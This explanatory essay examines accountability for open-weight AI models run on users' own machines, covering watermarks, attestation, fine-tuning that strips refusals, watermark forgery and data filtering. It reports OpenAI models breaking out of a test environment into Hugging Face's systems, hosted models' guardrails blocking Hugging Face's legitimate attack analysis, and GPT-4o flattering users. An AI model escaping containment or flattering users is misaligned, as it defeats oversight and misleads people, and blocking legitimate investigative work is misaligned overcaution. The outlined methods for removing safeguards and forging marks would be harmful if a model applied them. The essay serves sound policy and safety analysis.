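# Who is accountable when a user runs an open-weight AI model on their own machine

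## Open weights, the parties, and what it takes to stand behind a claim

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Roughly speaking, the software running a language model cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic that multiply them by the weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

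That loop doesn't need a connection to the company that trained the model. Anyone with the weights, a program to run them and enough memory has a working copy, which keeps working even if the company changes its mind about the release or closes down.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI prefer "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) because most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the formal open-source definition requires. Outsiders can therefore run and test these models but cannot retrace how they were made.

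Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), or about four and a half bits per parameter. Few people own a machine that could run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, requires eight data-centre graphics chips and at least $200,000, before the cost of servers. It also describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, and runs on a personal computer.

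"Running it yourself" can mean more than one thing. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" for running a model on one's own hardware, and "self-hosting" for running it either there or on a rented cloud machine. In "managed hosting", another organisation looks after the infrastructure. The same open weights can be hosted in any of these ways. On the day K3 was released, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

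### Hosted and local use

A user of a hosted service sends text to the provider's computers and receives only the answer. The provider can read and filter requests, close the account, replace the model overnight or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the file, but it could not change or withdraw the copies people already had.

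A provider that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model works only where people downstream choose to install it. Shipping a filter with the weights doesn't help much, since Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A developer also can't undo the release of a model's weights, though it can release a closed model later.

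Local use has real attractions, and most of them come from the same loss of outside control. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main repository for open weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models. The logs held real attack commands, and the models' safety guardrails blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and kept the sensitive data in-house.

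In that episode, Hugging Face could know exactly which model it ran and on what data, but Z.AI, which built the model, could not observe any of it. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, treats "operational control and records" as a component of an AI system, separate from the weights. When a developer publishes weights, that component passes to whoever runs the copy.

### How common this is in 2026

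Open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones that many people have a practical reason to use them. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this measure, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because a month had passed. The measure may slightly understate the lag, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

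The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model at least half a year behind in cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese-language news story on Hugging Face's autumn report, reports that Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks in a software-engineering test, compared with 74% for the leading model. On a test of scientific work, however, an open model from DeepSeek scored 13%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other open models scored under 10%.

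The same story reports over 3 million public models on Hugging Face, more than 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. But 1.5% of the model repositories draw 99.2% of the downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion make up only 1%. So the model on a private person's machine is probably small, and most people use the very large models in the news through somebody else's servers.

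It is much harder to say how many people run models at home. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but "using" an open model includes paying a provider for access. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, but all that traffic passed through a company that could count it. Download counts record when a file leaves the repository, but not what happens to it afterwards.

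### The five parties

The question of who is accountable for an open-weight model involves five roles. The *developer* trained the model and released its weights. A *modifier* changes the released weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller set of data. A *host* stores and distributes the files. A *deployer* runs a model to serve others, and a *user* gives it inputs.

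| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Its training data, its own tests, the original weights | Future releases, but no copy already downloaded |
| Modifier | The weights it received and its own fine-tuning data | Anything in its copy, and the description it uploads with it |
| Host | Uploaded files, account details, download counts | Whether a file stays on offer |
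| Deployer | Its copy, the surrounding software, and whatever it logs of its users' requests | The model, the filter, the logs and the terms of service |
| User of a hosted service | Their own questions and the answers | Their questions, and whatever settings the deployer offers |
| User on their own machine | Everything stored there | Everything stored there |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Hugging Face is usually a host, but in July it was also a user, running a model on its own machines.

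A developer can enforce its terms against some parties more easily than others, as the Kimi K3 licence shows. Willison reports that the licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months. Moonshot can hope to enforce this because such businesses advertise, but it has no way to find someone who copies the file to a machine at home.

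Suppose a developer releases a general chat model. A modifier fine-tunes it on tax questions and uploads the result to a host. An accountancy firm downloads this version and runs it for its clients, behind a filter meant to block requests for help with hiding income. A private person downloads the same version and runs it at home. A client of the firm and the private person both ask whether they can deduct the cost of a home office, and they get the same wrong answer.

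### Accountability and its neighbours

The usual definition of accountability comes from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a customer who can leave.

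The accountancy firm has several such relationships. Its client can demand to know why it chose this model and whether anybody checked the answers, and can take the complaint further if the explanation is poor. The private person has nobody to ask, because no one promised them anything and whoever modified the model may be known only by a username. The tax office is a forum in their case, but it will question the person who filed the return.

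Accountability is often confused with blame, legal liability and technical traceability. *Blame* is a moral judgement that anyone can make. A newspaper reader, for example, may blame the developer, who has never heard of the tax copy. *Legal liability* means that the law can make someone pay or suffer a penalty. A party can be liable even if it behaved impeccably, as with strict liability for defective products. A party may also owe an explanation when it has no legal liability. *Technical traceability* is the ability to follow a file or an output back to its source. A forum may need that as evidence, but traceability doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Even proof that the tax copy descends from the developer's model would not establish who should have caught the mistake about home offices.

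Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to check claims about the model but harder to check claims about its use. Tse and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the benefits of release, because independent researchers can compare what a developer said about a model with how it behaves. But Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

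### When a party can stand behind a claim

To hold a party accountable, people need something definite to ask about, usually a claim somebody has made. A party can stand behind a claim if it knows the fact, can show it to a sceptic, and loses something if the claim is false. All three conditions are necessary, and in the tax case it is easy to find parties that meet only some of them.

The developer has a reputation to lose and may keep careful records, but it does not know what output the client received from the firm's copy of the model. The private person knows whether a filter was running at home but has no good way to convince anyone else, since they control every file they might offer as proof. A modifier with a throwaway account might know what went into the fine-tuning and even publish the data, but loses nothing if the description is false, because they can open another account the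 next day.

The loss a party risks can be a fine, damages, a contract, a professional licence or a good reputation, as long as it is large enough to matter to that party. The test does not determine whether a claim is true. A private person who says their filter was on may well be right, but an outsider has only their word for it.

Four claims from the tax case raise most of the difficulties:

- **"This is the file we tested."** The developer makes this claim about its release, and it matters because test results hold only for the file that went through the tests. The tax copy is a different file. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, according to Tse and colleagues, so the developer's results do not carry over to it automatically. For the original release a sceptic has an unusual advantage, since they can download the weights and run tests of their own.
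- **"This copy derives from that model."** The modifier is best placed to know this. Others care because flaws in the original may have come along with it, and so may licence terms. If the modifier keeps quiet or lies about the origin, someone else has to establish it from the copy.
- **"The filter was on when this answer was produced."** Here the subject is an event, and possession of the weights settles nothing about it. The firm may have logs, which it wrote itself. At home the only witness is the person who could have switched the filter off.
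- **"I published this text."** Suppose the private person posts the home-office answer online as advice. This claim ties the post to a person and leaves the software out of it. It stays true whether the tax copy wrote every word, some other model did, or the person typed it all by hand.

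## What full control by the user means for any signal

The private person in the tax case can't prove that a filter was running. The same problem affects any *signal*, meaning any information from which an outsider is supposed to learn something about a model or its use, such as a watermark in an output, an entry in a log, or a signed statement that a certain program was running. How bad the problem is depends on how much of the machine the user controls.

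### Degrees of control

Seven parts of the system matter. The first three are the *weights*, the *decoder*, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the software places ahead of the user's text. The next two are the *filters* and *logs*. The *operating system* sits beneath all of these, and whoever controls it can read any program's memory, change the clock or feed a program false information. The last part is the *secret keys* that manufacturers put in many chips. Such a chip can sign a statement with its key, but its design keeps the key from leaving the chip.

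A user with full control can read and change all seven.

| Situation | Weights and decoder | System prompt and filters | Logs | Operating system | Can the user read the chip's keys? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service running open weights | Provider, though the user may get a few settings | Provider | Provider | Provider | No |
| Rented cloud GPU | User | User | User, but the cloud company has its own billing records | User, on the cloud company's hardware | No |
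| Locked phone, using the maker's own AI tools | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | No |
| Home PC | User | User | User | User | No |
| PC whose owner can open the chip package | User | User | User | User | Yes |

Public weights give the user no extra control when the model runs on a hosted service. A user who rents a cloud GPU has almost full control, but the cloud company knows who is paying and can switch the machine off.

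A phone maker that decides what system software may run can build a signal into its own tools. Apple (2026) announced in June that pictures from its Image Playground tool would automatically carry SynthID, a hidden watermark developed by Google. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reports that the mark arrived with that update and also covers some photos edited with AI. Apple's new image model runs on its servers, so this is partly a hosted service. Apple's control also covers only its own tools, and an owner who wants an unmarked picture can make it on another device.

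No such company is involved when a user runs the model at home, but most home users still lack one item on the list, the ability to open a chip package and read a key from its circuits. That takes laboratory equipment and skill, so full control in the strict sense is rare. But this ability matters only if the signal depends on a key stored in a chip's circuits. An ordinary log file doesn't, and neither does a watermark whose key sits in a program's memory, so a home PC already gives its owner all the control they need over these signals.

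### The argument against compulsory signals

Suppose a law required every copy of a model to mark its outputs, or to report that its filter was on. The general objection runs as follows:

1. The user's machine computes the signal.
2. The user can skip or change any step of that computation.
3. An outsider sees only what the user sends.
4. So a missing signal proves nothing about what happened on the machine.
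5. If the user can also read the secret that produces the signal, they can attach it to anything, so a signal that is present proves little.

A user who runs a model on their own machine can easily skip a step such as text watermarking. In the usual design, the model computes its probabilities, the decoder uses a secret key to tilt them slightly towards certain tokens, and a detector with the same key later looks for the tilt. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that someone with the weights can pick tokens from the untilted probabilities instead. The text is just as good, and nothing in it shows that the user skipped the watermark. Filters and logging programs are equally easy to leave out.

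At least one developer of open-weight models, Z.AI, accepts this. The framework Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI lists the absence of enforceable content labels among the risks of open release, and acknowledges that developers can't trace a particular misuse back to its source. Z.AI had no obvious reason to exaggerate these risks, since it publishes open weights.

A missing mark can still be decent evidence that an image is real. Suppose 50 of 100 images are AI-made and 45 of those 50 still carry a mark. Only five of the 55 unmarked images, or about 9%, are then AI-made. But a missing mark is worthless as evidence when someone had a reason to remove it, and that person is usually the one an investigator is looking for.

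Careless people do get caught. In the summer of 2026, an image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, apparently in extreme distress, spread on Reddit and X. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image, and that the mark had survived screenshots. Whoever made the image either didn't know about the mark or didn't bother to remove it. A signal can therefore be useful for sorting ordinary traffic even if it is useless as a barrier, but a law that treats it as a barrier is harder to justify.

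The first and third premises can also be challenged. The first no longer holds if the developer keeps part of the computation. In *split deployment*, some layers of the model stay on the developer's server, so the user's machine can't produce an answer alone. Another method uses *homomorphic encryption*, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The developer releases only an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Casper and colleagues report that existing tools for this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas a fairly small chat model for a personal computer has several billion. They add that neither arrangement counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model on their own.

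As for the third premise, an authority could try to see more than the user sends. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that monitoring personal computers would violate people's rights and be impractical. Police with a warrant can seize a particular machine and may find traces the owner forgot to delete. But they need a suspect first, and a careful owner will have had time to delete those traces.

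### Copy protection as a precedent

Film and music companies faced a similar problem with digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts what buyers can do with a digital copy. They wanted people to be able to play a film but not copy it, so buyers' own players had to contain the means of unscrambling the disc. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. They had worked out the method by reverse-engineering a software player whose maker had protected its key badly.

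The next generation of discs was better protected because the licensing body could revoke a player's key if it leaked. New discs would then not play on that player until its owner updated it. In 2007 people extracted keys from software players, the licensing body revoked them, and new keys leaked soon afterwards. Keys stored in hardware have generally lasted longer. But even a secure player has to show the film unencrypted, so a camera pointed at the screen can record it. Similarly, someone can strip a signature from a paragraph of text by retyping it.

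Still, DRM gave the companies leverage that open-weight developers lack, because a buyer needed a working key to watch the film and the companies could threaten to withhold it. A downloaded model needs no key, and the part of the software that produces a signal adds nothing the user wants. Encrypting the weights to try to regain that leverage would mean giving up open release.

DRM also shows how one skilled person can help many others get around a technical control. Most DVD owners couldn't have written DeCSS, but they could download it. Similarly, most people who run a model at home will never edit its weights or rewrite a decoder, and they don't need to if someone else has uploaded a version without the signal.

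### A secret that the hardware guards

One way to avoid this problem is to keep the signing key inside a chip, where the user can't read it. If the key never leaves the chip, the owner of a home PC can't copy it and sign their own statements.

Even if the key stays secret, an owner can get a false statement signed if the chip signs anything the operating system sends it. The hardware must also check which software is running and include the result in the signed statement. This is the basis of remote attestation, which can give an outsider a reason to believe a signal from a machine someone else owns.

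*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes basing policy on this. Developers could still distribute weights widely, but chips would check compliance wherever a model runs and limit the computing power available to workloads they couldn't verify. The paper makes a policy argument and does not test such a system. It also names old hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties as problems for the transition.

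Old hardware is a serious obstacle for a compulsory scheme. A guarded key helps users who want to prove something, but anyone else can run the same weights on a machine without the chip and send no statement. An outsider therefore has a reason to trust a signal that is present but still learns nothing when it is missing, so the hardware addresses the fifth step of the argument but not the fourth.

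Closing that gap would require a model that can't run anywhere else. Casper and colleagues call this *hardware locking*, which ties a model to specific secure hardware. They say it has precedents in ordinary software but expect it to help with safety only in niche applications, partly because poorer developers would lack access to the specialised hardware. Hardware locking also can't restrict weights that are already public.

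### A signal that the model can't do without

The other approach leaves the user free to change anything but ties the signal to the model's abilities, so that removing the signal leaves the user with a bad model.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. The scheme changes the biases in the model's last layer, which are numbers that make each token a little more or less likely. Before release, the developer adds a small random amount to each bias and keeps the amounts as a secret key. Text from the marked model then contains slightly more of the boosted tokens, and a detector with the key can add up this evidence to detect the watermark.

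An attacker who knew the original biases could remove the mark by subtracting the difference. The proof assumes that the attacker has only a rough idea of the original values, centred on the marked ones. The attacker therefore has to change the biases in one particular direction, without knowing which, in a space with one dimension for each of the *n* tokens in the vocabulary. Nearly all of a guessed change goes in the wrong directions. Adding the mark takes a change of size proportional to √*n*, while removing it takes one of at least the order of *n*/√(log *n*), which is larger by a factor of nearly √*n*. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √*n* is about 224, and a change that much larger damages the text.

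The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Christ and colleagues say they have to limit the attacker's knowledge, because someone who could train a good model could ignore the marked one. A user can also avoid the marked model by downloading an unmarked one, which takes far less skill. The proof for text covers only attackers who alter the last-layer biases. The paper gives an informal argument that wider changes wouldn't help the attacker and leaves the formal version to later work.

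That restriction matters in practice because, as Gloaguen and colleagues found, no prominent open model has a bias in its last layer. The developer would have to add one, and the user could switch it off. *OpenMarkX* (2025) makes the same objection. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes how an attacker could also reset the whole last layer and retrain it until the model writes fluently again. The theorem shows that a mark can be hard to remove under stated conditions, but present models don't meet them.

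Even a perfect mark of this kind would support only some of the claims in the tax case. It could link a text to a family of models, but it couldn't show that a filter was on, since the model works without one.

### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident

People often confuse three terms for protection. Something *tamper-proof* would be impossible to alter. Something *tamper-resistant* is hard to alter, but the term means little until someone states how much money, time or skill the alteration takes, or how much quality is lost. Something *tamper-evident* may be easy to alter, but the alteration shows, as with the seal on a medicine bottle.

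No test can establish that a mark in a model is tamper-proof. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines a mark as removable if some other network behaves the same on all ordinary inputs but lacks the mark. A checking program can show that one attacker's candidate fails, but certifying the mark would require ruling out every possible candidate. Casper and colleagues set a similarly modest aim for safeguards inside the weights. Enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so developers can at best make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome.

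Tamper evidence depends on what the recipient expects. A broken seal on a medicine bottle is alarming because every genuine bottle leaves the factory with an intact one. Most text and pictures on the internet never had a mark, so if someone completely removes the mark from an AI-made picture, it looks like any other unmarked file. A platform could distrust everything without a signature, but that would include files from honest people whose cameras and computers can't sign them.

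### Removal and forgery

Someone can defeat a signal by getting rid of it where it ought to be (*removal*) or by attaching it where it doesn't belong (*forgery*). *KeyBound* (2026), a paper on watermarks for synthetic speech, lists these as separate goals for an attacker, and a scheme can be strong against one and weak against the other.

A forger doesn't always need the secret. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of image watermark that sits in the random noise from which a picture is generated. A forger needs one marked picture and an image model of their own. They run the model backwards to recover an approximation of the noise, including the mark. They can then generate a completely different picture from it, or subtly alter a real photograph until running the model backwards on it gives the same noise. An earlier defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55% of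 the altered photographs and up to 46.2% of the newly generated pictures as genuine.

Wang and colleagues address this with a tamper-evident design, in which the noise carries both the mark and a coded summary of what the picture shows. If a forger transplants the noise, the summary no longer matches the new picture, and the detector reports a forgery rather than an unmarked file. In their tests, the detector accepted none of the altered photographs and at most 1.8% of the newly generated pictures. The image model's weights may be public, but the design relies on a closed service that keeps the watermark key and the network that writes the summaries away from its users. A home PC would need both to make marked pictures on its own.

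Removing a mark and forging one harm different people. Removal protects whoever made a harmful output and hurts the person in the fake picture, who can't show where it came from. Forgery hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as a photographer whose real picture is dismissed as AI-made or a developer blamed for an image its model never produced. Forgery should therefore be the main worry for anyone who wants to punish people because a mark is present, and removal for anyone who wants to clear them because it is missing.

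A detector's mistake can do the same damage as a forgery. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The politicians could at least dispute the result in public while a national charity investigated.

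Forging a watermark is easier with an open-weight language model. Gloaguen and colleagues don't regard forgery as a fundamental security problem in this setting, because anyone with the marked model can make it produce harmful text that carries a genuine mark. That is reasonable for the developer, since nobody should read such a mark as the developer's approval, but forgery can still harm other people. Suppose the private person in the tax case wrote the home-office post by hand, and the tax copy carries a watermark. A hostile reader could have the tax copy lightly rewrite the post, then circulate the marked version as the original. The writer could offer drafts and file dates as a defence, but the writer could have altered those too.

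## What a developer can promise about safeguards after release

Watermarks and logs come from the user's machine after release. A developer's statement about its model can rest on work done earlier, while the developer still had the only copy. The company that trained the original chat model in the tax case might want to make any of three promises:

- "The released file refused these requests in our tests."
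- "The file lacks this dangerous knowledge."
- "Copies will stay safe."

The developer can know whether the file refused the requests, because the developer ran the tests, and a sceptic can repeat them on the downloaded weights. It can gather good but not conclusive evidence that the model lacks certain knowledge, since a failed search may not have been thorough enough. It can't know that copies will stay safe, because a modified copy, such as the tax one, didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

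How much evidence the developer can offer depends on the kind of safeguard it used.

### Filters and trained refusals

Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, have released separate models that screen requests and answers. Tse and colleagues think these filters are worth shipping because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build on. The accountancy firm might well want one. But a user can choose not to run the filter, so a developer that supplies one still can't promise how the model will behave. Only the firm, if anyone, can promise that the filter is on.

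After a model's main training, the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them. The further training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. People who can edit the weights can remove the refusals while keeping most of the model's abilities.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals withstand tampering. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had tried to harden. Of the nine kinds of tampering it applied, seven were deliberate attacks and two were fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate accidents.

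For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the settings that produced the most harmful model, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. When they dropped it, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

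Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. One hardening method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model it produced got only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. In early experiments, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93, so greater size didn't seem to help.

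Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. With carefully chosen settings, a method called Booster cut one model's score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, none of the defences retuned in this way kept the score below 0.82. Whether Booster can truthfully be called effective therefore depends on the attack.

Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. In other researchers' tests, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps.

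Part of the difference can come from what a paper allows the attacker to do. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small part of the model and excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain that part, on the grounds that they take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be a sensible limit for an experiment, but a person with full control of a machine can try all of these attacks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the attacker chooses the data, settings and number of updates. The defence succeeds if the attacker can't get a model that is both compliant and still capable.

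Users can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In the TamperBench tests, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 on the harm scale after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, lists safeguards that survive ordinary further training as an open problem in its call for proposals, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

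The person who modified the chat model in the tax case may have weakened its refusals just by teaching it about home offices. Neither that person nor the developer would know unless somebody tested the new copy. So a developer can't promise that modified copies will stay safe, even if everyone who modifies them means well.

TamperBench covers refusals only. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

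### Leaving the knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. If developers remove text on a dangerous subject before this stage, the model has much less material to learn it from. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which is harder than getting it to produce information it has already learned.

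O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. They then used a public set of multiple-choice questions to measure the models' proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to biological weapons that are fairly harmless in themselves.

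The filtering method has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of keywords and accepts it if it contains fewer than two of them. This check takes very little computing, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed it. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

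For the main part of pretraining, they used a blunter filter than this description suggests, removing every document that the keyword check caught (8.42% of the total) without running the second model. They used both stages only in the final part of training, and only for some of the models. They preferred losing harmless biology texts to letting dangerous ones through.

When the filtered models had to answer the proxy questions without seeing the list of options, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

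They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated the rival defence. A modifier who makes the tax copy by training a filtered model on tax questions is therefore unlikely to teach it virology by accident.

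Still, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much work, and their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think finding good data may be harder for a real attacker, because the proxy texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, but they did not test how much data an attacker would need. As with DeCSS, only one person has to succeed, because others can then copy the result.

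Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A second defence helped, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

It is unclear whether leaving a subject out of training still limits a model once it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper can read it without the model. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and a model trained on the subject may likewise be better at this than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues know of no study that tests this directly on large models. Until there is one, a developer can say that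 a model lacks knowledge of a subject, but not that it can't help a user with it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that filtering training data seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and only a small share of documents contain them, whereas it needs no special knowledge to write offensive text.

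### When filtering made no difference

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

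Casper and colleagues contrast this result with *Deep Ignorance* and conclude that filtering can prevent a model from gaining technical abilities, but that its success may depend on the details. They add that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

The two results are compatible. Halving a collection of biology texts can leave many facts in place, because they appear in more than one document. The gpt-oss comparison was also looser, since gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate models that may differ in other ways, while *Deep Ignorance* compared matching models trained on different data. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore the better evidence on whether filtering can work. The gpt-oss result shows that "we filtered the training data" is a weak promise unless the developer also tests whether the model lacks the knowledge.

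More recent work mostly supports filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's other abilities. The effect of filtering grew with model size, and in their largest models, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power.

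But those largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for models as large as Kimi K3. A very capable model might infer some of the missing facts from what it does know. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether the findings apply to biological sequence models, whose developers already rely on filtering.

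A sceptic can check for missing knowledge by asking the model questions and trying to retrain it. Checking how the developer trained the model is much harder. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it left certain data out, without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say this would take too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters trained on trillions of pieces of data. For now, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of its data or inspect the data themselves, which few developers allow.

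### Testing the worst case

Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer can run worst-case testing, which imitates an attacker fine-tuning the model for harm. The developer removes the model's refusals, tries to make it as good as possible at dangerous tasks, and measures the result. A low score on this test is stronger evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities than a low score from the ordinary model, because the ordinary model may score low only by refusing.

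In 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools to make the model better at biology and cybersecurity, and reduced its refusals to nearly zero.

The resulting model scored below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model of a few months earlier, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and beat it by one point on that one. On outside biology tests, it was about level with o3 and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek with web access. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model fell short of "High"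 capability, which in biology is OpenAI's label for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

This was a serious effort, but it had gaps. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try putting the filtered documents back. They also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the one people downloaded. They say the two had similar abilities, which is probably right.

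The result also goes out of date quickly. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little to what other open models could already do, but that comparison used the models of mid-2025 and would come out differently today. Wallace and colleagues also warn that each release in a series could look acceptable next to the one before, yet together they could add up to a dangerous level of capability.

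OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its method, including METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but would not share them, so readers cannot compare the published scores with those thresholds.

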